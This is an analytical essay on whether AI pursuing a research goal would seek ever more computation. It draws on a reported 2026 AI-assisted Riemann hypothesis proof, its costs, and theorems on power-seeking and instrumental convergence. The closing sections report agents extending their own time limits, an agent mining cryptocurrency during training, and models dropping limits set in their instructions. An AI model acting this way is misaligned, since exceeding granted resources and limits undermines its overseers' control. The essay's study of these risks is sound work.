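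Some benchmarks limit spending because their designers want to compare skill rather than budgets. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 solved 75.7% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, within a spending limit of $10,000. With 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%, which cut its errors in half. The organizers' 2025 contest allowed each entry only about $50 of computing for the whole test. A developer working under such a limit can raise its score only by using the computation better. If there were no limit, an AI that cared only about its score would have a reason to seek more hardware until it had solved every puzzle.

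### How wording changes the task

Small changes to a request can move it from one row of the table to another. "Find a drug that works" is capped once the requester defines what counts as working. Suppose the effects of candidate drugs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a drug works if it is at least two standard deviations better than average. About one candidate in 44 qualifies, so a search that tests candidates in random order stops after 44 tests on average.

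The goal "find the best drug" has no such stopping point. The best of a thousand candidates will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9 and the best of a billion about 6.1. Each thousandfold increase adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. Chemists estimate that there are around 10^60 possible small molecules, and an AI that lost nothing by searching would have reason to test them all.

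Computation also can't fully replace the trial. If a simulation's errors are as large as the real differences between drugs, the apparent winner among a million candidates will on average be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for the true best, because the AI will have partly selected for lucky errors. Running more simulations of the same kind won't correct the errors they share. An AI asked for the best drug would therefore seek laboratories and patients as well as computers.

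An AI asked to "find a better drug than any competitor's" has to keep searching until the competitors stop. If it is asked to "find the best of these 10,000 compounds, according to this test", it can finish by testing each compound and comparing the results. Accuracy targets can also be capped or open-ended. Someone who asks for 99% reliability on a fixed set of cases will gain little from a further tenfold reduction in errors, but someone who asks for as many nines as possible (99%, 99.9%, 99.99% and so on) will value each tenfold reduction as much as the last. Asking for certainty can make a task open-ended too. The task "find a drug that has passed this trial" ends with the trial, but an AI told to "make sure that the drug works" could keep testing it for as long as any doubt remains.

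## The proof of 2026 and what machine mathematics costs

In 2026, two Anthropic staff members used the company's AI model, Claude, to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked it for a proof in the summer and got a weaker theorem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician, worked with it through the fall and announced a complete proof on November 20. The two projects are the closest anyone has come to testing the request in the thought experiment.

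### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler version of the hypothesis, which concerns equations over finite number systems. Stepanov counted the solutions of such an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated m times, there can be at most d/m solutions. For example, a polynomial of degree 10,000 with 100 repeats at each solution allows at most 100 solutions, and more repeats at the same degree would lower that limit. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was hard to see how the method could work for the original hypothesis.

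The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's own timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and Alpöge recognized one of the arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeats. By October 9 he had a result about repeated derivatives on a special family of curves. From October 19 he worked with an identity that proves the finite version of the hypothesis just by comparing the signs of its terms. The next day he chose a particular weighted sum over the primes to bound, but he still needed a substitute for the repeats.

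The substitute is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has the same effect as one more repeat. Alpöge credited Claude with proposing the chain's length, which is √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge had chosen which two ideas to combine and in what setting. Claude then did most of the technical work and, he wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line." Some of that work was in areas that Alpöge admits he doesn't know well.

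*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns combinations of sums like

G(y) = Σ Λ(n) × (y/n − 1) − y × log(y) + (1 + γ) × y,

where n runs from 1 to y, γ is Euler's constant, and Λ(n) is log(p) if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise. The theta lifts show that, in stretches from Y to Y^(3/2) with Y as large as one likes, these combinations stay below about y^(1/2). A zero with a real part greater than ½ would eventually push them through that ceiling, so no such zero exists. The zeros in question are arranged symmetrically about ½, so none can have a smaller real part either.

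The same argument covers the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how the primes are distributed among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An AI that started from the axioms alone would have had to discover that mathematics first.

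### Minutes to check, years to understand

Andrew Sutherland, who had said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the hypothesis, was one of the first people to check the proof. His log, published as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), shows that all 175,187 files compiled on the day of the announcement. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. An independently written checker, nanoda, accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took a little over three minutes on 64. No checker found an error, although older versions of two checkers could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions, and five files exceeded a third checker's step limit until Sutherland raised it.

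Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four tests for AI-written Lean code eight days earlier. The formal statement must match the ordinary one, and the code must compile, prove that statement, and not exploit a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied all four tests. They ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the files could not interfere. Two checkers, con-leche and a sister program, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, which reduced the worry that every checker might share a flaw.

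Understanding the proof takes much longer. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were, with this one last. Alpöge released only the code, explaining that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Frank Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that this figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages, which is still more than anyone is likely to read.

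The most ambitious attempt to explain the proof in the first days was a 265-page draft that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements. It proves none of these outright, so readers still have to trust the Lean code for them. On November 25, Luke Sernau's team posted a much shorter Lean version. It is still 76,000 lines of code, but it may make a full explanation easier.

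One advantage of having no written proof in Alpöge's case is that there is only the code to check. Torres describes a paper arguing that the Lean code OpenAI released with an earlier result doesn't match the accompanying written proof, so successfully checking the code doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, responded on December 4 in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification is not enough under the institute's rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. Winning the prize is thus a different task from the one in the thought experiment, and harder to finish, because an AI would have to teach the proof to living mathematicians.

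### What comparable results used

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published how many tokens or machines the proof used, or how much money it cost. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not say how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in handling AI and how much from better models and more computing, but suspected some of both.

Figures are available for several other pieces of machine mathematics from 2026. Most are in output tokens, which the table converts to dollars at $25 per million, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The energy column uses Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that ChatGPT needs about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical answer of 500 tokens, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

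| Project | Output tokens | Time | Cost | Energy | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta zeros (Anthropic, August) | 31 million | Two sessions | $775 | 19 kWh | A partial result |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean (Anthropic, August) | 6 billion | 11 days | $150,000 | 3,600 kWh | Lean accepted the proof |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | 130 billion | 88 hours | $3.25 million | 78,000 kWh | The model resolved the problem |
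| Ten proofs (OpenAI, August), each | Under 80 million, inferred from the cost | Unknown | Under $2,000, as reported | Under 48 kWh | A proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Undisclosed | 41 days by the timeline | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | A proof |

These conversions are rough because the companies used research models that they don't sell, and those may be several times more expensive to run than the models used for the price and the energy estimate. The table also leaves out the cost of training the models, the salaries of the people involved and most of the text the agents had to read.

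Sumner's project is the closest of these to the opening of the thought experiment. As Anthropic tells it, he asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's arguments. His other messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question have a real part of exactly ½, up from the previous record of 41.6%. It then downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was new, wrote it up and recommended that a human expert check it.

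This project fell well short of its stated goal and used about as much electricity as an American home uses in 15 hours. Claude's doubts that it could make progress hindered the project more than any shortage of hardware did.

Andrew Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so Claude's task was to translate a simplified version of his proof into Lean. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which, so that each agent can see what to prove next. The final run began on August 7 and produced about 13 million lines. Six billion tokens in 11 days is about 6,300 a second. Roughly 60 agents would produce that many at a hundred tokens a second each, which fits Anthropic's description of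 "dozens" of agents.

Better organization was decisive here, as good lemmas were in the 100-step proof example. In a smaller experiment on the same platform, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

The most expensive project in the table concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Like the Riemann hypothesis, the problem was on the Clay institute's list of prize problems. OpenAI's model proved that the equations can break down. If it wrote all 130 billion tokens in the 88 hours before the resolution, it averaged about 410,000 tokens a second, roughly the output of 4,000 agents. At $25 per million tokens, the run cost more than three times the prize money.

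Even that count may leave out some of the work. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied all allegations about the proof's origins. If Buckmaster is right, people had already done some of the search for a promising approach, which no token count includes.

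### The attempts nobody reports

None of the projects in the table stopped because it ran out of money. The table is poor evidence of how often this happens, though, because a company whose model uses up its budget without proving anything has no result to announce. Estimates of the cost of a proof based on published successes will therefore be too low.

OpenAI's October release gives some idea of how far the cost of a successful attempt understates the true cost of a result. Torres counts 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded, at least partly, on about one in eleven. If every attempt cost the same, the true cost of each result was nearly eleven times the cost of the attempt that produced it. The ratio is probably much higher for famous problems. Many people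 must have asked an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, and hardly any published what they spent.

The computation reported for a successful project can also leave out its failed attempts. Anthropic's figure of six billion tokens seems to cover only the run on Prove2Me, although about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from the earlier attempts.

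The Fermat project, which used about 460 tokens per line of Lean, allows a guess at part of the undisclosed figure. At that rate, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would have taken about eight billion tokens, or $200,000. This estimate covers writing the formal proof but not finding the proof, which could have taken many times more. Alpöge has said he expects most of the original argument to be unnecessary, so a more careful project might have used much less.

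### A warning named in advance

Almost nobody expected the proof so soon. Kai Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Metaculus forecasters expected a solution around 2035. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. These forecasts were badly wrong partly because nobody could measure beforehand how close a proof was.

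Within hours, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, but the same process might soon enrich it further. He argued that methods that make an AI good at proofs should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI.

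He also made a statistical point. When AI solved other famous problems, a skeptic could reply that there were many such problems and AI had solved the ones that happened to suit it. That reply is much weaker for a problem chosen beforehand, though it keeps some force because the people who chose the problem were guessing how hard it was. Some observers concluded that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares accepted this but replied that radically more efficient AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too.

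This warning is closer to Sutherland's remark than to the 2001 story. Yudkowsky's concern in 2026 is that a machine able to find a proof must be close to having other, more dangerous abilities. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) shares this concern. He considers the upheaval in his own profession "small potatoes" beside what the proof suggests about AI's ability to do AI research. He argues that mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity all have much in common with AI research, and that AI has improved enormously at all three within a year. He fears that within months AI could begin to improve itself in a runaway process, leaving little time to prevent a superintelligence that takes control from humanity.

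An AI can use a proof assistant to check a proof at once, with very little computation. But an AI researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works usually has to run an experiment, which can be slow and expensive. AI research is most like mathematics when experiments are small and quick and have a clear score, and least like it when researchers must choose which large experiments to run.

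In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Josh Snider (2026) agrees that very capable AI is coming soon but thinks the proof should not make anyone more pessimistic. He considers it lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before the ability to act freely in the wider world. Claude also stayed trustworthy as it became far more capable. It didn't give up, steer Alpöge toward an easier problem or break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider argues that an AI like that might do the research needed to make its successors safe.

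Two commenters objected. One asked what Snider meant by acting in the wider world, and was unsure how research differs from it, except that research involved no robot. The other thought robust alignment, meaning control that survives a superintelligence's efforts to escape it, might not exist. In that case, a brilliant AI researcher would have nothing to find, but would still do its best if people told it to try harder.

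Snider's evidence about Claude's behavior is also thin. He infers from the absence of news that nothing bad happened, and he describes Claude as working unsupervised for weeks, whereas Alpöge describes constant collaboration. Yudkowsky's argument also raises a problem for Snider's plan. If AI is improving fastest at work that a computer can check, it will help less with alignment, because nobody has a program that can tell a safe AI from an unsafe one.

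Williams takes neither side. He mentions Bostrom's version of the computronium story and says the proof may be a sign that AI is terrifyingly close to the superintelligence Bostrom and Yudkowsky have warned about. He also says AI's ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. He writes that "nobody knows for sure" what the proof means for the pace of AI progress.

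### What survival shows

Mowshowitz headed one section of his post "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You", and simple probability supports him. Suppose someone thought an AI able to prove the hypothesis was equally likely to carry a 10% or a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Once the proof arrives and everyone survives, that person should lower the probability of the 10% risk only from 50% to 47%, because the chance of survival was 90% at the higher risk and 99.9% at the lower. Only someone who had thought catastrophe nearly certain should change their estimate much.

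The story claims that an AI could seize a solar system's worth of computers and that none of its other goals would stop it. Survival is especially weak evidence about these claims, because Alpöge did not give Claude a project that required seizing anything, and he was there to guide it.

The event does test the claim that more computation keeps raising the chance of success, up to the scale of a solar system. For this theorem, more computation stopped helping far below that scale, because the proof now exists and further hardware can't make finding it any more likely. Running every computer at New Carlisle, the largest AI data center, for all 41 days of Alpöge's timeline would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in about ten trillionths of a second, and the project surely used far less.

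An AI deciding in October whether to dismantle the planets would not have known this. It would have seen a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years and a forecast of 2035. If it lost nothing by building more computers, even a small chance that existing data centers could not find the proof would have been reason enough to start. The problems that AI has solved so far are necessarily ones that existing hardware could solve. The mass gap, the half of the Yang–Mills problem that remains open, may need a few more weeks of the same kind of work, or it may need more computing than the Earth could supply.

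## Whether a trained AI would pursue a research goal this way

In the 2001 and 2002 versions of the story, the AI simply has the proof as its final goal. Nobody installs a final goal in a modern language model, so such a goal would have to come from training.

### A request is not a final goal

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. A request to prove a theorem comes later, as text, and the model responds with the habits it learned in training. These usually include following instructions, refusing to hurt people and stopping when the work seems finished. The request guides the model without replacing its other dispositions, much as an architect who agrees to design a house still wants many other things.

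*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes being optimized for a purpose from searching for ways to achieve a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched through possible shapes, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Training could likewise make a model excellent at proofs without giving it the goal of producing them. If the trained model does search through plans, its goal may still differ from the training objective.

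That uncertainty also supports the opposite worry, that training might produce goals nobody asked for. Although Thorstad (2026) criticizes the arguments for AI catastrophe, he describes small cases of this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One program, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. A model rewarded whenever a proof assistant accepts its work might similarly learn to pursue acceptances in general.

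*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because developers can't state their intentions exactly and training never fits the stated objective perfectly. It concludes that we should expect a general-purpose agent under strong pressure to perform to pursue misaligned goals. Thorstad accepts the gap but questions its size. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but no one needs to fear it. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about people, or be able to achieve so much of some other goal that this outweighed its concern for them.

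Whether another goal can outweigh an AI's concern for people depends partly on whether that goal is capped. Suppose an AI values an intact Earth as much as 1,000 proofs. If its only other goal is to prove one theorem, it will never destroy the Earth to do so, but if it wants to prove as many theorems as possible, it will destroy the Earth once it expects this to yield more than 1,000 extra proofs. A training accident that turned "prove this theorem" into "prove theorems" could therefore be more dangerous than one that halved the AI's concern for people.

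Persistence is a more likely by-product of training for research. Snider counted Claude's tenacity in its favor. How developers train a tenacious model determines what else it learns. A model that always works on a fixed set of machines never learns that acquiring more would help. But if it can start as many copies of itself as it likes and its score depends only on the result, training encourages it to start a great many. Developers can discourage this by deducting points for the computing it uses.

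### Understanding what the mathematician meant

A machine able to rebuild the solar system would surely understand that the mathematician wanted to stay alive. Language models already understand such things. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumors to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. One answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do after months of independent work, but it does show that a model can interpret a request in light of aims that nobody listed.

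Bostrom replies that the AI may understand what people meant but have no reason to act on it. This assumes that a very intelligent agent can keep a foolish goal. Müller and Cannon (2021) challenge that assumption in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, arguing that the standard case for AI as a threat to human existence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. They argue that people, who have general intelligence, can reflect on their goals and change them, so a superintelligent AI should be able to do so too.

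Müller and Cannon give the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a program suppose it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they also suppose it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit arbitrary, because a program that can look beyond the game for new methods should also be able to look there for better goals.

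They consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to claim that no goal is better than any other, which would leave the program nothing to discover. The other is to claim that the program could recognize the right goal without being motivated to pursue it. They think either claim would need a substantial defense. They also accept that they may be wrong, and that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage.

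Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone is bad, but intelligence also involves rejecting false statements. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the number of games won", the statement that killing everyone is bad is false, and a more intelligent program is less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the program can see that the statement is true without caring. Likewise, the AI in the Riemann story could know that the mathematician wants to live and not share that goal, just as a chess player knows that the opponent wants to win.

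Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely change an AI's goal. An AI that considers replacing its goal can only judge the new goal by the one it already has. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually its current one. The exceptions are bargains. In one of his examples, a paperclip maker agrees to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems because a more powerful AI offers it 10^17 paperclips for doing so and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds otherwise. By the same reasoning, someone who already had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be able to trade it for the safety of the Earth.

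Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the idea that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They argue that an agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and that it can't fail in this way once it has dropped the goal. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but a machine that chooses actions by their predicted effect on the number of paperclips will still avoid dropping the goal.

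Häggström's own reservation is that an AI might discover an objective morality and act on it, which could protect people. This would require that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that knowing it makes the agent act on it. If each condition had an even chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Even if all three held, the true morality might not favor human survival. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but concedes that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes from the start that an AI can have a stable goal such as making paperclips.

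He is right that understanding alone doesn't protect anyone. But companies train language models to do what people mean, and people reward answers that reflect that meaning. If this training succeeds, the model's goals depend on what the person asking wants, so better understanding makes the model safer. The objection is much stronger for a language model than for the machine of 2001, whose only goal was the proof. How strong it is depends on how deeply the training shapes the model's goals, which can't be inferred from the model's intelligence.

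### Bounded tasks and agents told to keep going

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that advanced AI need not be a single agent with plans for the world. People want particular jobs done, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a proof. A system can do each of these with a fixed amount of computing in a fixed time, and customers will prefer one that uses less. Even AI research could be divided among many such systems, with one proposing designs and others testing them.

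On this view, people specify the amount of computing when they order the job, just as a laboratory books a week on a supercomputer. The service has no reason to want more unless its training gave it an interest in what happens after the job. Drexler thought that even very ambitious planning could work this way, with several systems proposing competing plans and criticizing one another's, and people then choosing among them.

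One reply is that customers will also want agents. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that can decide what to compute and what data to collect will learn faster and be worth more than one that waits for instructions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also expects people to build more capable agents because these can replace human labor. The projects of 2026 support both sides. The agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean worked through a map of separate theorems, much as Drexler would have recommended. But Sumner's instruction to keep going on the Riemann hypothesis set no budget, and Claude decided how to divide the work.

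Limiting each job also does not limit the whole project. Suppose a coordinating program orders proof attempts that each use at most 100 hours on one processor and have a one-in-1,000 chance of success. If the program orders another attempt after every failure, it will use up to 100,000 hours on average. If no proof exists, it will never stop, even though every job stays within its limit. The total therefore needs its own limit, which the customer's bill usually provides. But the bill does not limit an agent that can earn money or get computing elsewhere.

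Drexler's argument shows that useful research doesn't require an AI like the one in the thought experiment, and that developers can avoid building one. Whether they will depends partly on commercial incentives, because customers with unsolved problems will pay for an AI that keeps working on them.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Some researchers believe that an AI would predictably seek power even if training left it with goals that nobody could predict. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and they cite Minsky's remark about the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the fear they want to make precise.

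Their model has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows the policy with the highest total reward, counting later rewards less. The power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before, R(s) is the reward in s, V(s) is the best total reward obtainable from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Suppose rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If the agent can move to any of n states and remain there, the formula gives n/(n + 1). A shutdown state, which leads only to itself, has a power of 0.5. With nine states to choose from the power is 0.9, and with 99 it is 0.99.

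The main theorems don't depend on a particular distribution of rewards. For any reward function, they concern all the ways of reassigning its values to different states. If one state offers every option that another does, up to relabeling, and some extra ones, then at least as many of these reassignments make the first state more powerful as make the second more powerful. The optimal action also tends to be the one that keeps more options open. If an agent can stay forever in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, a random assignment of rewards will make shutdown the best choice one time in ten. The paper only conjectures that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

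The model also leaves out why the AI in the story seeks computers. An optimal policy already specifies the best action in every state, and the theory ignores the computation needed to find it. If the available actions were keystrokes and the reward were for printing a correct proof, the optimal policy would be to type the proof, and the agent would need no computers. More hardware can appear in the model only as a state from which the agent can reach more outcomes, and whoever builds the model has to add that explicitly.

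Thorstad also argues that showing power is useful to an AI doesn't show that the AI would disempower humanity to get it. Money would be useful to many people who would never rob a bank for it. He also points out that we learn little about an agent by reassigning its rewards. Someone who prefers helping an old woman across the street to robbing her would become a robber if the values they place on the two acts were swapped, but it isn't by luck that they avoided becoming one. Upbringing makes some goals far more likely than others, and so does training.

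One of his objections adds a region called Dreamland to the model. It contains many harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, and an agent that enters can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so a builder could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same. But then we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the argument that an agent would avoid shutdown is no longer convincing either. An AI that wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not enter Dreamland, because it would find no proof there. The example is a problem for predictions about random goals, but not for the original story, in which the goal is known.

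In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also assumes an agent with random desires, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources. His agent assigns a value to each complete way the world could go, independently of the others. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are. With three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best.

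He does find that agents tend to leave less to chance, to keep their desires in some simple cases, and to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees 100 prizes one at a time, can keep only one, and is equally likely to want any of them most. The first prize is its favorite only one time in 100, so it will wait 99% of the time. But preferring more later choices doesn't always favor safety. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brought another decision and refusing to play ended the game, such an agent could be more likely to play.

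Gallow assumes that the values an AI gives to different futures are independent, so two futures with the same proof but different numbers of computers have unrelated values. This excludes the goal in the Riemann story, where the AI cares only about the proof and values both futures equally. Gallow suggests that an AI that wanted digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to take apart humanity. That could be true of a very impatient AI, but one that cares about the total number of digits would gain from the interruption.

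Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He considers an agent that moves through a finite tree of decisions and chance events and maximizes its expected value over the final outcomes. He assumes little about the agent's goals, except that no outcome is favored in advance and the agent isn't indifferent to all of them. If one position lets the agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that position also lets the agent do better than it could from the other, whatever its goals, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Tarsney mentions money, energy and computing as resources that could have this effect, but calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" because it requires much idealization.

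Converting a planet into computers doesn't meet the condition in Tarsney's theorem, because it makes some outcomes more likely but rules out every outcome in which the planet survives. The theorem covers spare computers that an agent could leave unused, not the destruction in the story. An AI that wants only a proof would accept that loss, but this follows from its particular goal rather than from the theorem.

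Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can always predict which of two positions an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome instead of 92% likely to. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%. An AI that would be content only with a proof resembles the agent that likes only one outcome.

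His results are more informative about an agent that could achieve nearly any outcome with near certainty, a position that almost every goal would make attractive. They are much less informative about an agent among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

Of these theorems, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's comes closest to the story because it is about resources. Its agent trades with people only while trade brings it more than taking their resources would. The theorem can represent computers as resources that make new actions possible, including printing a proof, but it can't show that printing the proof would require a solar system of computers rather than a data center.

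Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that all such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the earlier brute-force example, the Sun's entire output raised the chance of finding a proof by 0.006 percentage points. If anything that raises the probability of success promotes the goal, then using the Sun's output does, though most people would say it hardly helps.

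### Models that lose track of a limit

Experiments can test some of this directly. In *BioBlue*, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) gave language models simple tasks in which more is not always better. In one, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, with too much as bad as too little. In another, it had to balance several such quantities. In others, it had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or divide effort between two goods that each became less valuable as it collected more. The runs lasted 100 steps, and the models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024.

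The models understood the tasks and often did well at first. In some runs, they later began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the others, and they usually did not recover. In other runs, they did well until the end. A test of only a few steps would have missed this failure.

These results support the concern about long-running agents, because the model stopped following a limit in its instructions. They are weaker evidence of a hidden desire to maximize. A language model reads its earlier actions before choosing the next one, so it may have just continued a pattern of increases. The practical danger could be similar either way, but a reminder or an outside limit should correct repetition more easily than a real goal. These models are also far weaker than those of late 2026.

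### Too much thought and too little

Studies have found that reasoning models often allocate their effort poorly. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Xingyu Chen et al., 2024) reported that one model produced 13 solutions to the sum in the title, using about 900 output tokens. Under the theory of metareasoning, the solutions after the first few had practically no value. The extra checking resembles Bostrom's AI recounting its paperclips, but a simpler explanation is that training rewarded correct answers with little or no penalty for length.

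On hard problems, the same kind of model can give up on good ideas too soon. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Yue Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in correct ones, and changed their line of thought far more often. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct line of thought that the model had abandoned. The models had enough computing but used it badly, and discouraging these changes improved their accuracy without further training.

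In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) made puzzles harder and measured how much the models wrote. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models wrote more as disks were added, but wrote less as they neared the point where they began to fail, although they had plenty of tokens left. An AI that cared only about solving the puzzle would have used all its tokens. But a tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so a model might reasonably decline to write out the full list. Critics pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

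Neither pattern fits an agent that weighs the value of each computation against the resources it uses. Developers have commercial reasons to correct both, since customers pay for wasted tokens and complain about wrong answers. Correcting them will make models better at recognizing when more computing is worthwhile. Whether models then request too much depends on how heavily training penalizes computing use.

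### Agents that take more than they were given

A few incidents come closer to the story. In 2024 Sakana AI reported that when its research agent's experiments ran too long, the agent sometimes tried to extend its time limit instead of making them faster. It was seeking more computation for its assigned work, though on a far smaller scale than in the story. Engineers working with Alibaba later reported that an agent in training had used some of its computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency. This case is stranger because the mining didn't serve the agent's assigned task.

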